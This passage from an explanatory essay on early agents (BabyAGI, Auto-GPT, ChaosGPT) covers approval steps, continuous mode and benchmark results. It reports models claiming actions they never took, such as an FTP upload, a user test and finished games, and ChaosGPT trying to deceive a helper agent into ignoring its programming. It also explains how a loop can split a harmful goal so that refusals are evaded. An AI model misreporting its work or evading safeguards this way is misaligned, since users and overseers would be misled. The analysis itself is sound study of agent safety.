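Outside programmers soon offered changes to BabyAGI, some of which Nakajima couldn't understand. He didn't enjoy reading other people's code, so he let volunteers maintain the main project and kept modifying his original script himself. He gave his versions animal names because he doesn't remember numbers.

One of them, BabyCatAGI, ran to about 300 lines and fixed most of what went wrong in the weather report. According to E2B, a company that keeps a directory of agents, BabyCatAGI creates its task list once, so the list can't keep growing. Each task can use the results of the tasks it depends on, and a search tool fetches and extracts text from web pages. The program then combines the results into a summary. BabyCatAGI was less of an agent than the original because it no longer invented new tasks, but it was more useful and had access to the web.

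By late 2023 Nakajima was using these programs regularly for research. Before a call with a large company, he would have one look up the firm's business units and suggest three uses of language models for each. He then skimmed the ideas and picked the good ones himself, so a person was again reviewing the program's output before acting on it. He admitted that his own versions weren't very stable and that he sometimes used somebody else's instead. He advised starting with work that people wish they had time for and avoiding critical tasks, because at first the AI would do them worse than a person.

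The project later moved away from task lists. The notes to Metacast's *Building AI That Builds Itself*, an interview from October 2024, mention seven iterations of BabyAGI, as well as a coding agent called Ditto and BabyAGI 2o, an agent meant to build itself. When Ecosyste.ms last checked the repository, in May 2025, it had 21,445 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and had last been changed in November 2024.

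The 2023 script is now archived, and VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)* lists it as no longer in active development. The repository that keeps the BabyAGI name contains an experimental framework for storing and running functions, small pieces of code that each do one job. AI Agent Store, a directory that checked it in July 2026, reports that the framework can also try generating new functions when a task needs them. Developers must supply credentials, review the generated code and monitor its execution.

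## Auto-GPT, GPT-4 with web access, files and code

Auto-GPT had a set of commands that could take actions, which the original BabyAGI lacked. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer who went by Significant Gravitas online, posted it on GitHub on 30 March 2023, according to both Digital Trends and Latent Space. In a 1 April post that Gizmodo reproduced, he announced that the program could now write and run Python code, which would let it "recursively debug, develop and self-improve".

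Like BabyAGI, Auto-GPT started out as an automated entrepreneur. Richards first called it Entrepreneur-GPT, and an early prompt told the model to run businesses "with the sole goal of increasing your net worth". In one early run, the model searched for business ideas, then output a command that didn't exist, "Evaluate and select ideas". It then passed the problem to a second instance of the model, which picked blogging with affiliate marketing (earning commission on products that the blog recommends). When the next step was to build this business, the model again output a nonexistent command, and another instance gave ten points of generic advice on blogging.

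Richards soon let users choose the goals. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital reported that Auto-GPT passed 100,000 GitHub stars on 21 April, more than the programming language Go had, while BabyAGI had 12,000. Starring a project takes one click, so these counts measure interest rather than use. At least some of the users weren't programmers. New Atlas' *The insane promise* was written by a reviewer who had last written code in the 1980s, and who got Auto-GPT installed by pasting the instructions and error messages into ChatGPT and asking what they meant.

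### One turn of a story about flowers

A programmer with the username stevenic worked out Auto-GPT's main prompt and spent a night running it through GPT-4 by hand. His post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, uses an agent named Story-GPT as the example. Its role was to write stories, and its only goal was to write a short story about flowers.

1. **The prompt.** The program puts together the agent's name, role and goals, a list of constraints, the available commands and the required format for a reply. It adds earlier messages and any stored text that seems relevant.
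2. **The reply.** The model returns text in JSON, a format that programs can read. One part holds its "thoughts", with separate fields for reasoning, a plan, criticism of its own work and a summary for the user. The other part holds a single command. For the flower story, the first command was a Google search for types of flowers and their meanings.
3. **The parser.** A piece of code extracts the command's name and arguments from the reply.
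4. **Approval.** The program shows the user the thoughts and the proposed command, then waits.
5. **Execution.** The program runs the function that matches the command. In this case, it returned a list of rose colours and what each one stands for.
6. **Memory.** The program saves the result with the model's reply, and both go into later prompts. The next prompt ends with a request to choose another command.

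Models often produced faulty JSON, so Auto-GPT tried to repair replies that didn't parse. It first tried fixing the punctuation, then tried the text between the first and last curly brackets, and finally used a model to fix the reply. The code also matched a few commands that models tended to invent with real ones, so "create_file" counted as "write_to_file" and "search" as "google". For any other unknown command, the program sent back an error message instructing the model to use only the listed commands. These measures helped keep runs going, but the program sometimes had to guess what a reply was supposed to mean.

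By default, memory was a file on the user's computer. Pinecone, the database that BabyAGI used, was one of several optional replacements.

The prompt also required the model to make decisions "without seeking user assistance". The closest thing to an ethical rule was an instruction to pursue simple strategies "with no legal complications". The self-criticism was about doing the job well and efficiently. In the flower example, the model flagged possible plagiarism and clichés in advance.

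The user asked only for a short story about flowers, but the last two steps of Auto-GPT's seven-step plan were to generate a cover image and to send the story and image to the user "via tweet". The prompt listed a command for tweeting, and the model included this publicly visible action in its plan for a harmless goal. The published example stops well before that step, so it doesn't show whether the model would have posted the tweet.

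### What the commands could reach

The prompt in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* lists twenty commands.

| Commands | Purpose | Contact outside the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| google, browse_website | Search the web, or answer a question about a page | Yes, with search engines and websites |
| clone_repository | Copy a code project | Yes, with the site that hosts it |
| generate_image | Make a picture from a description | Yes, with OpenAI's image generator by default |
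| send_tweet | Post on Twitter | Yes, and the public can see the result |
| start_agent, message_agent, list_agents, delete_agent | Create and manage further model instances | Only with OpenAI |
| evaluate_code, improve_code, write_tests | Ask a model about a piece of code | Only with OpenAI |
| read_file, write_to_file, append_to_file, delete_file, search_files | Work with files | No |
| execute_python_file | Run a Python script | Depends on the script |
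| do_nothing, task_complete | Skip a turn, or end the run | No |

Every turn also sent the prompt to OpenAI.

Apart from tweeting, the commands that went beyond the user's computer only fetched information. The list had no command for sending an email or paying for anything, so the program that ordered the lasagne ingredients would have needed an addition to Auto-GPT. People soon wrote plugins that, according to New Atlas, let Auto-GPT answer emails, manage Instagram accounts and trade shares and currencies.

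The riskiest command was probably execute_python_file. The model could write a Python script with write_to_file and then run it with this command, and the script could send messages, download files or contact any server the model chose. The rest of the command list was therefore a poor guide to what the program could do.

Richards and the volunteers who worked on the code built in some limits. File commands stayed inside a workspace folder unless the user changed a setting. Later versions added a command for downloading files and two for shell commands, which go directly to the operating system, and the program left all three out of the prompt unless the user had allowed them. If the model output a shell command anyway, the program refused to run it and sent back a message ending "Do not attempt to bypass the restriction." Only the setting blocked the command, since the message was just more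 text for the model. The execute_python_file command stayed on the prompt's list of commands whatever the setting.

Auto-GPT's commands for starting other agents just opened further conversations with a model, usually the older GPT-3.5, which replied in text. In the flower run, the prompt for the "Idea Generator" agent left out the flower meanings found in the search. Stevenic concluded that the main model could have made every decision it passed to another agent, and removing these agents from his own version cut the number of model calls by about half.

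### The approval step

By default, Auto-GPT needed the user's approval before it acted. According to *Auto GPT*, an early README (the file that introduces a code project), users had to type "NEXT COMMAND" after each action. By mid-April, the README for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* listed shorter options: "y" to authorise one command, "y -N" to authorise the next N commands, and "n" to exit. Users could also type feedback for the model.

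Approving commands one at a time let users stop a tweet, a deletion or a script before it happened. A user who noticed the program repeating the same search could also quit before paying for another one. In Karnofsky's terms, the program had to "report" each command before it could "execute" it.

How well this worked depended on whether the user could tell what a command would do. A search query is easy to judge, but a command to run a Python file is not, unless the user opens the file and can read Python. The thoughts displayed with the command did not help much, since the model generated them too and they could describe things the program could not do.

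When Avram Piltch tested Auto-GPT for Tom's Hardware, he asked it for a Windows tutorial. After a first draft, the model's thoughts included a plan to test the tutorial on a group of users and gather feedback. Piltch couldn't see how it would do this and wondered whether it was about to email people. He approved the step to see what would happen. About ten seconds later, the model wrote that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received". The text had barely changed, and no users had tested it. Nothing bad came of it, but Piltch, a journalist paying close attention, had authorised an action without knowing whether it involved contacting strangers.

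Most people would pay less attention over time. A run could take dozens of steps, nearly all of them searches or small file changes. Someone who has typed "y" thirty times without incident will probably do no more than glance at the thirty-first command.

Users could type "y -N" to approve the next N commands without reviewing them, so "y -100" authorised a hundred commands that the model had not yet written. In the flower story, the first few steps are harmless research, and a user might reasonably approve the next twenty at once. If the model then followed its plan, one of those twenty would post a tweet. Karnofsky would have waived review only for steps with a good record, whereas Auto-GPT let users waive it for any command.

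Continuous mode removed the approvals. Significant Gravitas wrote in the README that it was "NOT recommended" and "potentially dangerous", because the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The README also used continuous mode as its example of how to pass options to the program, and the code included a small file that started the program in this mode on Windows. Continuous mode and "y -N" went through the same check in the code, which asked for permission only if continuous mode was off and no pre-approved steps remained. A user who typed "y -100" was thus running a hundred steps of continuous mode, perhaps without realizing it.

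The model can also treat text on a web page as an instruction, a problem called prompt injection. If nobody checks Auto-GPT's commands, it may follow directions that didn't come from the user.

The README also recommended a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the real one, for tasks that needed high security. It told users to read any plugin's code, since a plugin could run any Python and steal the keys to their accounts. It warned that the program might break the law or depart from normal business practice, and made users responsible for all such actions. A careful user could run Auto-GPT fairly safely by following this advice, but none of these precautions were built into GPT-4, and the user could switch off or ignore all of them.

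### First trials

Piltch's best result was a website. He invented a company called Geek-in-Chief Designs and asked for a home page, a contact page and a privacy policy stating that the firm collected no user data. He also listed stopping as a goal, because he had seen how long these programs could run. Auto-GPT had a command for ending a run, but the model had to output it.

After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, Piltch had three web pages. According to Tom's Hardware, the design and writing were poor. The home page included praise for a "team of experienced developers" that did not exist. Under the privacy policy, the company could collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour, the opposite of what he had asked for.

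During the same run, the model wrote about uploading the pages to a web server. As far as Piltch knew, Auto-GPT had no function for this, and he hadn't supplied a login. No upload took place, but the model later wrote about its "successes with FTP(S) transfer". BabyAGI had similarly recorded invented temperatures. The problem was harder to spot with Auto-GPT because some of the recorded actions, such as creating the files, were real, and a user could tell which only by checking.

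After its imaginary user test, the Windows tutorial put the Start button in the wrong corner and confused the Start menu with a separate program, Start11. Piltch complained that Auto-GPT never asked for the details a human designer would have requested, but the prompt had told it not to ask. He also thought he could not intervene before the end, although the README described a way to give feedback after each action. Perhaps he had a different version, or the option was easy to miss. He could not find a practical task that either Auto-GPT or BabyAGI did well.

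The reviewer at New Atlas tried four jobs:

- **Campfire songs.** Auto-GPT picked five songs and put lyrics and chords into text files, after swapping one song for another without mentioning it. It then started looking for more songs and spent ten or more steps wandering around music sites, until the reviewer stopped it.
- **A birthday card.** After ten minutes it returned the text that the reviewer had supplied, along with three short bullet points about the design.
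- **Technology stories to write about.** It got caught in repeated Google searches almost immediately.
- **A social media account.** After twenty steps it had written one bland strategy document and was stuck in another round of searches.

The songs were the most successful of the four. For comparison, the reviewer gave the same goals to ChatGPT with an add-on for web access. ChatGPT quickly returned a list of songs with links to song sheets, but none of the links worked. The reviewer had not yet seen Auto-GPT finish a job and stop by itself.

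Sequoia Capital's staff also tried agents on jobs such as email digests and travel plans. They found the examples compelling, but reported that agents often struggled to carry out their own sub-tasks and got stuck repeating the same one. Sequoia invests in technology companies and was inviting agent builders to get in touch, so it had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

### Demonstrations and finished work

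Posts on Twitter were much rosier. On 7 April, Sully Omar posted that Auto-GPT had built him a website in under three minutes. The New Atlas reviewer looked at websites announced this way and found that they tended to be a contact form on a coloured background. Such a post shows that a run produced something once, but it leaves out the failed attempts and usually any later check that the result works.

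At the end of April, Joshua Browder wrote that he had given Auto-GPT access to his bank account, financial statements, credit report and email, and that it had saved him about 218 dollars. Most of the saving seems to have come from cancelled subscriptions and a refund for aeroplane Wi-Fi. He also reported that it had negotiated a discount from the cable company Comcast in a live chat. Browder ran DoNotPay, which sells automated help with such disputes, and he had connected the model through DoNotPay's own software. The reviewer suspected that this software handled most of the tasks and that the post was good marketing.

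David Steen, another developer, reported that his agent, CryptonautGPT, had signed a cryptocurrency transaction and exchanged one currency for another. His own additions to Auto-GPT enabled it to do this.

Neither case is good evidence that Auto-GPT could manage money well. Both are still relevant to the non-agency claim because, if the accounts are accurate, a program containing a language model moved money and negotiated with a company's staff. DoNotPay's software may have handled most of the tasks, but it was part of the scaffold.

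*Why I Fired My AI Agent*, in The New Atlantis, reported more positively that AutoGPT had accomplished the goals while its user sat back and watched, though the title suggests that the user later stopped using it. Overall, the early accounts describe many actions but few finished jobs that anyone would have paid for. The developers had been fairly frank about this in the README, where they called the program "just an experiment" that might not do well in complex business settings and asked anyone who found otherwise to share their results.

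### The price of fifty steps

OpenAI charged 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of prompt and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of reply for GPT-4 in 2023. If a run has $n$ steps, with $p$ tokens in each prompt and $r$ tokens in each reply, its cost in dollars is

$$n \times \frac{0.03\,p + 0.06\,r}{1000}$$

The total for fifty steps depends heavily on how much history each prompt includes:

| Assumption | Prompt tokens | Reply tokens | Cents per step | Dollars for 50 steps |
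|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little history | 1,500 | 300 | 6.3 | 3.15 |
| Moderate history | 4,000 | 300 | 13.8 | 6.90 |
| Full 8,000-token window | 6,400 | 1,600 | 28.8 | 14.40 |

The last row matches a $14.40 figure that New Atlas took from AutoGPT.net. Each row is based on one GPT-4 call per step. Summarizing web pages, running helper agents and repairing faulty JSON would add to the cost.

These sums are modest for a job done well, but high for a birthday card with no design. At one step a minute with moderate history, a run left unattended in continuous mode for eight hours would cost about 66 dollars, whether or not it made any progress after the first ten minutes. Significant Gravitas told users to set spending limits with OpenAI. These limits were also a useful safeguard because they would stop a runaway program even if its user was asleep.

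The song finder cost far less than any of these estimates. It made 94 requests for about 45 cents, or roughly half a cent each. At GPT-4's prices, half a cent covers a prompt of about 160 tokens, or around 120 words, with nothing left for the reply. Auto-GPT's standard instructions alone ran to more than 300 words, so most of the requests cannot have gone to GPT-4. Some of those may have been the very cheap calls that turn text into numbers for the memory, but the rest probably went to GPT-3.5.

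This fits a description in a Packt book on Auto-GPT. The program had a "smart" model for tasks such as writing code and a "fast" model for the loop itself. The fast model was GPT-3.5 by default, because GPT-4 was slow enough to seem stuck. The code changed often that spring and users could alter the setting, so it is hard to know which model was used in any particular trial. But the README described the program as "driven by GPT-4", and many people who watched it repeat itself must have thought GPT-4 was failing, when in some of those runs GPT-3.5 was choosing the steps. The early trials are therefore weak evidence for any claim about what GPT-4 could not do. They still count against the non-agency claim, since even GPT-3.5 could keep choosing steps in a loop.

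## ChaosGPT, Auto-GPT told to destroy humanity

On 5 April 2023, six days after Richards released Auto-GPT, an anonymous user posted a video of ChaosGPT, a modified copy trying to destroy humanity. It produced some web searches and a few tweets, and harmed nobody. Most people were asking Auto-GPT for things like websites and song lists, which no developer trains a model to decline, so the ChaosGPT run is a more relevant test of the refusal claim.

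### Twenty-five minutes of video

The video runs for about 25 minutes, according to Futurism. The user gave the program a name, five goals and a character, which The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The goals were to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, manipulate people and become immortal. The user also switched on continuous mode, so nobody had to approve the commands. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) reports that the usual warning about this mode appeared at the start.

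Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. The model first proposed finding the most destructive weapons available to humans. The program searched Google for them, and the model identified Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, from a news article. According to The Decoder, the model then reasoned that it needed more power before it could have such a weapon, and that it could gain power by manipulating people, as long as it did so legally. Auto-GPT's standard prompt specified strategies "with no legal complications", which probably explains why the model planned to stay within the law.

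The manipulation took place on Twitter. The first tweet described Tsar Bomba and asked what would happen "if I got my hands on one?" The model's stated reason was to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. The second tweet, posted fifteen minutes later according to the times in Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT*, called humans "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and said that "we must eliminate them".

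The program also started a helper agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research on deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. The main model then generated a plan to deceive the helper and instruct it to ignore its programming. This didn't work, so the program went back to searching Google. Vice reports no further result before the video ends.

The Twitter account had 19 followers when Vice looked at it. A screenshot on Know Your Meme shows 111,800 views for the second tweet, and according to a TikTok caption on the same page, ChaosGPT had thousands of followers. Attracting followers was the only part of the plan that worked, though press coverage presumably brought in most of them.

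### What the coverage added

The reports rely on one video and one Twitter account, both belonging to an anonymous person who chose what to show. According to the video's description, ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT that used OpenAI's official API. Neither Know Your Meme nor The Decoder explains what the user modified. If the user changed the prompt, that could have made a refusal much less likely.

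It isn't clear whether ChaosGPT used GPT-4. The Decoder reported that it ran on GPT-3.5. Futurism and IFLScience mentioned GPT-4, but they were quoting Auto-GPT's general description, which doesn't show which model a particular user had selected.

Other claims had less support. IFLScience said the program was attempting to destroy humanity "right now, as you read this". Inquirer Technology called it "a malicious GPT variant", which implied a new model, but the user had typed goals into a program that called OpenAI's existing one. *Meet ChaosGPT* (Eliaçık, 2023) introduced it as "the evil cousin of ChatGPT" with plans to rule the world. Even Vice concluded that the AI believed inciting nuclear war was the easiest route to extinction, although the steps Vice described were essentially searching for information about a bomb and tweeting about it.

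In a thread called *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked how anyone knew that the program was still running. The user pointed out that it was basically Auto-GPT, so it could be on somebody's laptop and would stop when the laptop was off. The program's Twitter account remained active. On 9 April it answered several people by name, telling one that its programming was "flawless" and promising another a reward under its rule. Know Your Meme presents these answers as the program's attempt to recruit internet personalities. But Auto-GPT's usual commands included one for posting tweets and none specifically for reading replies. The person running ChaosGPT may have added such a command, pasted the replies in, or written the answers personally.

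### What the main model accepted and the helper refused

Auto-GPT puts the agent's role and goals into every main prompt, so unless the user had changed this, the main model was told at each step that its goal was to destroy humanity. No account of the video mentions the main model declining. A model that OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests thus produced a series of commands for an explicitly harmful goal. This counts against the refusal claim if the claim means that the model won't work for someone who states a harmful purpose.

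OpenAI's published claim was narrower, since it concerned requests for disallowed content. Most of the steps in the video would look ordinary to someone who hadn't seen the goal:

| Step | How it looks without the goal |
|---|---|
| Search for the most destructive weapons | A question for a history quiz |
| Read a news article about Tsar Bomba | Reading the news |
| Save the findings | Taking notes |
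| Tweet about getting hold of the bomb | A tasteless joke |
| Ask a helper to research deadly weapons | Possibly worrying, depending on the details |
| Tweet that humans must be eliminated | A threat |

It would be silly for a model to refuse to name the largest bomb ever tested, since any encyclopaedia has the answer. Only the last step is clearly objectionable by itself. A defender of the training could reasonably say that the model was playing a villain and revealed nothing dangerous.

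This defence works less well for a loop, which can split a harmful task into ordinary-looking prompts. ChaosGPT was a crude case because it stated its goal openly. Another program could keep the goal in the scaffold and send the model only the sub-tasks, so the model would receive no harmful request to refuse. A well-trained model might refuse to divide the goal into sub-tasks, but a person or a model with weaker training could do that instead. A check on the whole run, like the safety agent proposed for BabyAGI, would have a better chance of catching this.

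The helper's refusal is the best evidence in favour of the training. The helper kept refusing even when the main model tried to talk it round. Vice doesn't give the helper's prompt, so it is hard to know whether the helper refused because of the overall goal or just because the subject was weapons.

If The Decoder is right that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, the same model accepted the goal under one prompt and refused part of the work under another, and the difference would come from the prompts. The main prompt assigned the model a character and required a reply in a fixed format that included a command. That format had no obvious place for a refusal, although the model could have chosen the commands for doing nothing or ending the run. The helper only had to write a reply, as in an ordinary chat.

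In a chat, a refusal goes to a person, who may give up or feel embarrassed. In ChaosGPT, the refusal went back into the loop as another result to handle, so it blocked one sub-task without stopping the run. The main model tried persuasion, and when that failed, the program used Google, which doesn't require a reason for searches about bombs.

The ChaosGPT video doesn't establish a refusal rate. The user posted only one video, and viewers can't know whether the model declined in earlier attempts. Measuring the rate would require giving a known model the same goals many times, in a scaffold whose prompts others could inspect, and counting the refusals. The run doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 either, since those came from single prompts and ChaosGPT may not have used GPT-4. ChaosGPT also never got far enough to need anything dangerous, such as instructions for building a weapon,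 so the video doesn't show whether the model would have refused to provide it.

Futurism suggested that the project offered a glimpse of how ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard might handle the same command. I think this misreads the video, because those products had their own prompts and safeguards, and the request the helper had refused was an ordinary chat request.

### Somebody typed it in

People often responded to worries about hostile AI by asking why a machine would want to kill anyone. Within days of the video, Mowshowitz answered in *On AutoGPT* that "humans are going to tell it to do that". He wrote that however stupid an instruction might seem, it would be one of the first things somebody tried, and they would deliberately make it worse.

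He expected well-meant goals to cause trouble too. A sufficiently capable agent told to end world hunger, or to deliver coffee at eight every morning without fail, might take control of the future as the surest way to succeed. With ChaosGPT, catastrophe would not have been a side effect, because the user had asked for it directly.

Mowshowitz considered Auto-GPT harmless for the time being. He was glad that people were building agents from weak models, because otherwise they would face highly capable agents later with no practice.

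The number of users matters a great deal here. Suppose that each of $n$ people independently has a small probability $p$ of giving an agent a destructive goal. The probability that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If there are 100,000 users, roughly the number of GitHub stars Auto-GPT had by late April, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of doing this, the probability that at least one will is about 63%. If each has a one in 10,000 chance, it is above 99.9%. These values of $p$ are invented, but they illustrate why it is little reassurance that hardly anyone would do this when anyone can download the program.

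The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation directed by Dan Hendrycks, made a similar point that April in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2*. The newsletter said that ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to use dangerous weapons, but that if someone builds an AI that can cause severe harm, "it only takes one person to ask it to cause that harm". It called this an example of the "unilateralist's curse", a term that usually refers to well-meaning people who can each act alone, where the one who most underestimates the danger goes ahead. The term fits ChaosGPT's user reasonably well if they thought it was a harmless joke, but rather badly if they were malicious.

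The user was probably joking. They set up a YouTube channel and a Twitter account for the program, and one commenter on the forum LessWrong thought the user was "trying to maximize entertainment, not a working product". Like the rush to put GPT-4 in a loop, the run is weak evidence of how people would treat a system they feared, since most people who run such a program as a joke would presumably stop if it frightened them. But they would have to notice that the system had become capable, and a tool that anyone can download is also available to the few people who aren't joking.

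### Prosecution, publicity and poor planning

The comment about entertainment came from a long discussion under the LessWrong post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*. The post's author blamed "some clever chucklehead" for ChaosGPT and said the video gave them their first visceral fear of being destroyed by AGI. They thought ChaosGPT was too stupid to get far but would improve with every better model or scaffold.

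One reader wanted ChaosGPT's creator prosecuted. The reader disliked the emerging joke of people telling an AI to hurt them and laughing when it fails, because the habit would backfire with a system that could do real damage. They wanted people to treat such an attempt as deeply unethical, perhaps even as attempted terrorism. Another reader replied that this "seems like a bit much".

Others argued over whether prosecution was realistic. One predicted that governments would act only after something bad had happened, and that late-night comedians would mock any politician who tried sooner. Another thought existing law already covered the case. Somebody who rolls a boulder down a hill can be guilty of reckless endangerment even if it hits no one, and this commenter thought the same rule should apply to software. By that standard ChaosGPT's user probably did nothing criminal, since the law would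 apply only to the extent that the program was dangerous. The same commenter expected the video to do "immense good" for public awareness, but worried that nobody could tell in advance when a dumb bot would hit on a clever idea by accident.

One reader argued that ChaosGPT was no more dangerous than Auto-GPT with the goal of making cookies, because the danger lies in how hard a capable system pursues any goal. On this view, people who watch the video learn to fear villains when they should fear careless optimisation. Someone replied that this was a good point, and that the demonstration would be even more striking if an agent decided to destroy humanity as a step towards some other goal.

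Another participant claimed that if a smarter ChaosGPT killed everyone, the cause would be its lack of alignment, not its instructions. Someone replied that ChaosGPT was aligned with its user's intent, at least initially. Destroying humanity would be its goal, whereas for a misaligned system it would be a side effect or a step towards something else. Better training to follow instructions would therefore help in the cookie example but make ChaosGPT more dangerous.

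Some readers came away less worried. One had expected the program to meander around its goal without making progress, and found it even worse at planning than that. This reader took the failure as some evidence that people couldn't build an AGI by wiring GPT models together, but allowed that a stronger model or a cleverer set-up might work. When others in the thread blamed Auto-GPT's design, the reader replied that if GPT-4 had the necessary ability, even a crude scaffold should bring it out.

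ChaosGPT is a poor case for settling that argument. The main model may have been GPT-3.5, the goal was absurdly large, and the user had good reason to prefer an entertaining run to a competent one. The bad planning supports the incapacity claim for this program in April 2023. It doesn't support the refusal claim, because the main model's lack of progress was not a refusal.

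## How Auto-GPT scored on benchmarks

Reviewers in April 2023 judged Auto-GPT from a handful of runs, and the ChaosGPT video shows one run that its user chose to post. Benchmarks allow fairer comparisons between programs because they use fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule. Two 2023 studies tested Auto-GPT on general benchmarks, one with shopping and household chores and the other with questions that usually require a web search. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but together they help separate the model's contribution from the loop's.

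### Shopping and housework

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, June 2023) tested four language models in an Auto-GPT-style loop in two simulated environments.

WebShop is a simulated online shop with about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. The agent gets an instruction to buy a specific item, such as a folding faux-leather storage box measuring 60 by 40 by 40 cm for under 160 dollars. It can search, click on items, go back and buy. A purchase succeeds only if the product, its attributes, the chosen options and the price all match. Yang and colleagues used only the first 50 instructions, partly because GPT-4 was expensive to run.

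ALFWorld is a text game set in simulated rooms. The agent types commands such as "go to cabinet 4" to do chores like heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. The test used 134 games that were new to the trained models in the comparison.

Those were imitation models, small models that learn one kind of task from recorded demonstrations. There was also a simple rule for WebShop that always bought the first search result.

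| Agent | WebShop success | WebShop purchase rate | WebShop precision | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 68% | 35.3% | 48.5% |
| Auto-GPT with Claude | 14% | 96% | 14.6% | 8.2% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 86% | 14.0% | 7.5% |
| Auto-GPT with Vicuna, an open model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best imitation model | 22.7% | 100% | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| Buy the first result | 6% | 100% | 6% | not tested |

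With GPT-4, Auto-GPT bought something for 34 of the 50 instructions, a purchase rate of 68%. Twelve of those purchases were right, a precision of about 35%. The imitation model bought something every time. Yang and colleagues pointed out that a real shopper might prefer no purchase to a wrong one, which favours GPT-4. But on a score that gave partial credit for near misses, Auto-GPT with GPT-4 got 46 points, compared with 58 for the imitation model and 45 for buying the first result.

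The WebShop lead over the imitation model proves very little. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ attempts, an approximate 95% interval for its underlying success rate is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 12 successes in 50, the margin of error puts Auto-GPT's success rate at roughly 12% to 36%. The imitation model's 22.7% is equivalent to 11.35 purchases in 50, so Auto-GPT was ahead by less than one purchase. Even GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 in the shop, 12 purchases to 6, could be luck.

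The ALFWorld result is much stronger. Auto-GPT with GPT-4 won 65 of 134 games (an interval of about 40% to 57%), and the imitation model won 41 (about 23% to 38%).

Each plain Auto-GPT version was run only once, with almost no randomness in the model's output. A second run would probably have produced similar answers to the same 50 instructions, but it wouldn't have shown how the program performs on different ones. Auto-GPT was also allowed fewer steps than the imitation models, with at most 20 in the shop and 35 in the household games, compared with 100 and 50. However, Auto-GPT did poorly when the prompt only described the available actions, so Yang and colleagues added one to three worked examples of how to use them, which somebody who downloaded Auto-GPT in April and typed in a goal didn't have.

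The two environments also allowed only a few kinds of action. In WebShop, every move is a search or a click, so an agent can't visit music websites or announce a user test that never takes place. Auto-GPT's scores come from a much more controlled setting than the one in which reviewers had watched it lose track of its task.

Even on ALFWorld, Auto-GPT often reported success wrongly. The results include a completion rate, which seems to be the share of games that the agent declared finished. If so, GPT-4 declared 78 games finished and was right about 49 of them. It reached the goal in another 16 without declaring it. GPT-3.5 declared 116 games finished and was right about 9. Similarly, in Piltch's website run, the model reported a file transfer that had not happened.

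Yang and colleagues concluded that Auto-GPT had shown "its potential for practical use" but acknowledged that two tasks don't cover the range of real situations. Dhamani and Maher (2023), in *The Tyranny of Possibilities in the Design of Task-Oriented LLM Systems*, took the same WebShop score as a sign of limited success. They suggested that GPT-4 could use a tool when told to but struggled with extensive tool use, which involves predicting the effects of many actions, some of them delayed or out of order. Their caution about the score seems right to me, since failing three times in four is a poor record for a shopping assistant. But WebShop is a weak test of their explanation, because each click has an immediate result and a run lasts at most 20 steps.

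### GAIA

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, November 2023) introduced a test for general assistants that was closer to Auto-GPT's advertised purpose. Co-author Craig Swift was from AutoGPT, so the team had no obvious reason to make the program look bad.

GAIA has 466 questions, each with one short correct answer. An easy one asks how many patients a US government website lists as enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne. A hard one gives the assistant a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The assistant must identify the one who appears smaller, find the other members of that astronaut's training group, and work out which of them spent the least time in space, to the minute.

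The questions come in three levels. Level 1 questions usually need no more than one tool and five steps, while Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools. Level 3 questions have no limit on either. A program marks only the final answer, so an assistant that gets nine steps right and the tenth wrong scores nothing for that question.

People scored 92%. This figure comes from annotators who answered questions that others had written, and the team repaired or dropped questions when the annotators' answers showed them to be ambiguous. That probably raises the human score a little, but not nearly enough to explain the gap:

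| Method | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Minutes per Level 1 question | Minutes per Level 2 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 | 10.5 |

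GPT-4 could answer some questions without tools because it had memorised the relevant facts. With plugins it scored about 15% overall. Auto-GPT chose its own tools, but a researcher chose GPT-4's plugins for each question by guessing which abilities it would require. Mialon and colleagues therefore described the 15% as an estimate of what GPT-4 might score if it could choose plugins well by itself.

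Auto-GPT's percentages amount to 21 correct answers at Level 1 and one at Level 2, or 22 out of 466. GPT-4 alone averaged about 13 and 6, or roughly 20 in total. With the loop, the model therefore got about two more answers right overall, answering more of the easy questions correctly but fewer of the harder ones. GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, did better than either without any loop.

The loop also took about 40 times as long as GPT-4 alone at Level 1 and nearly 80 times as long at Level 2. It was slower than the human annotators at both levels. These times are approximate because they come from a sample of 20 questions.

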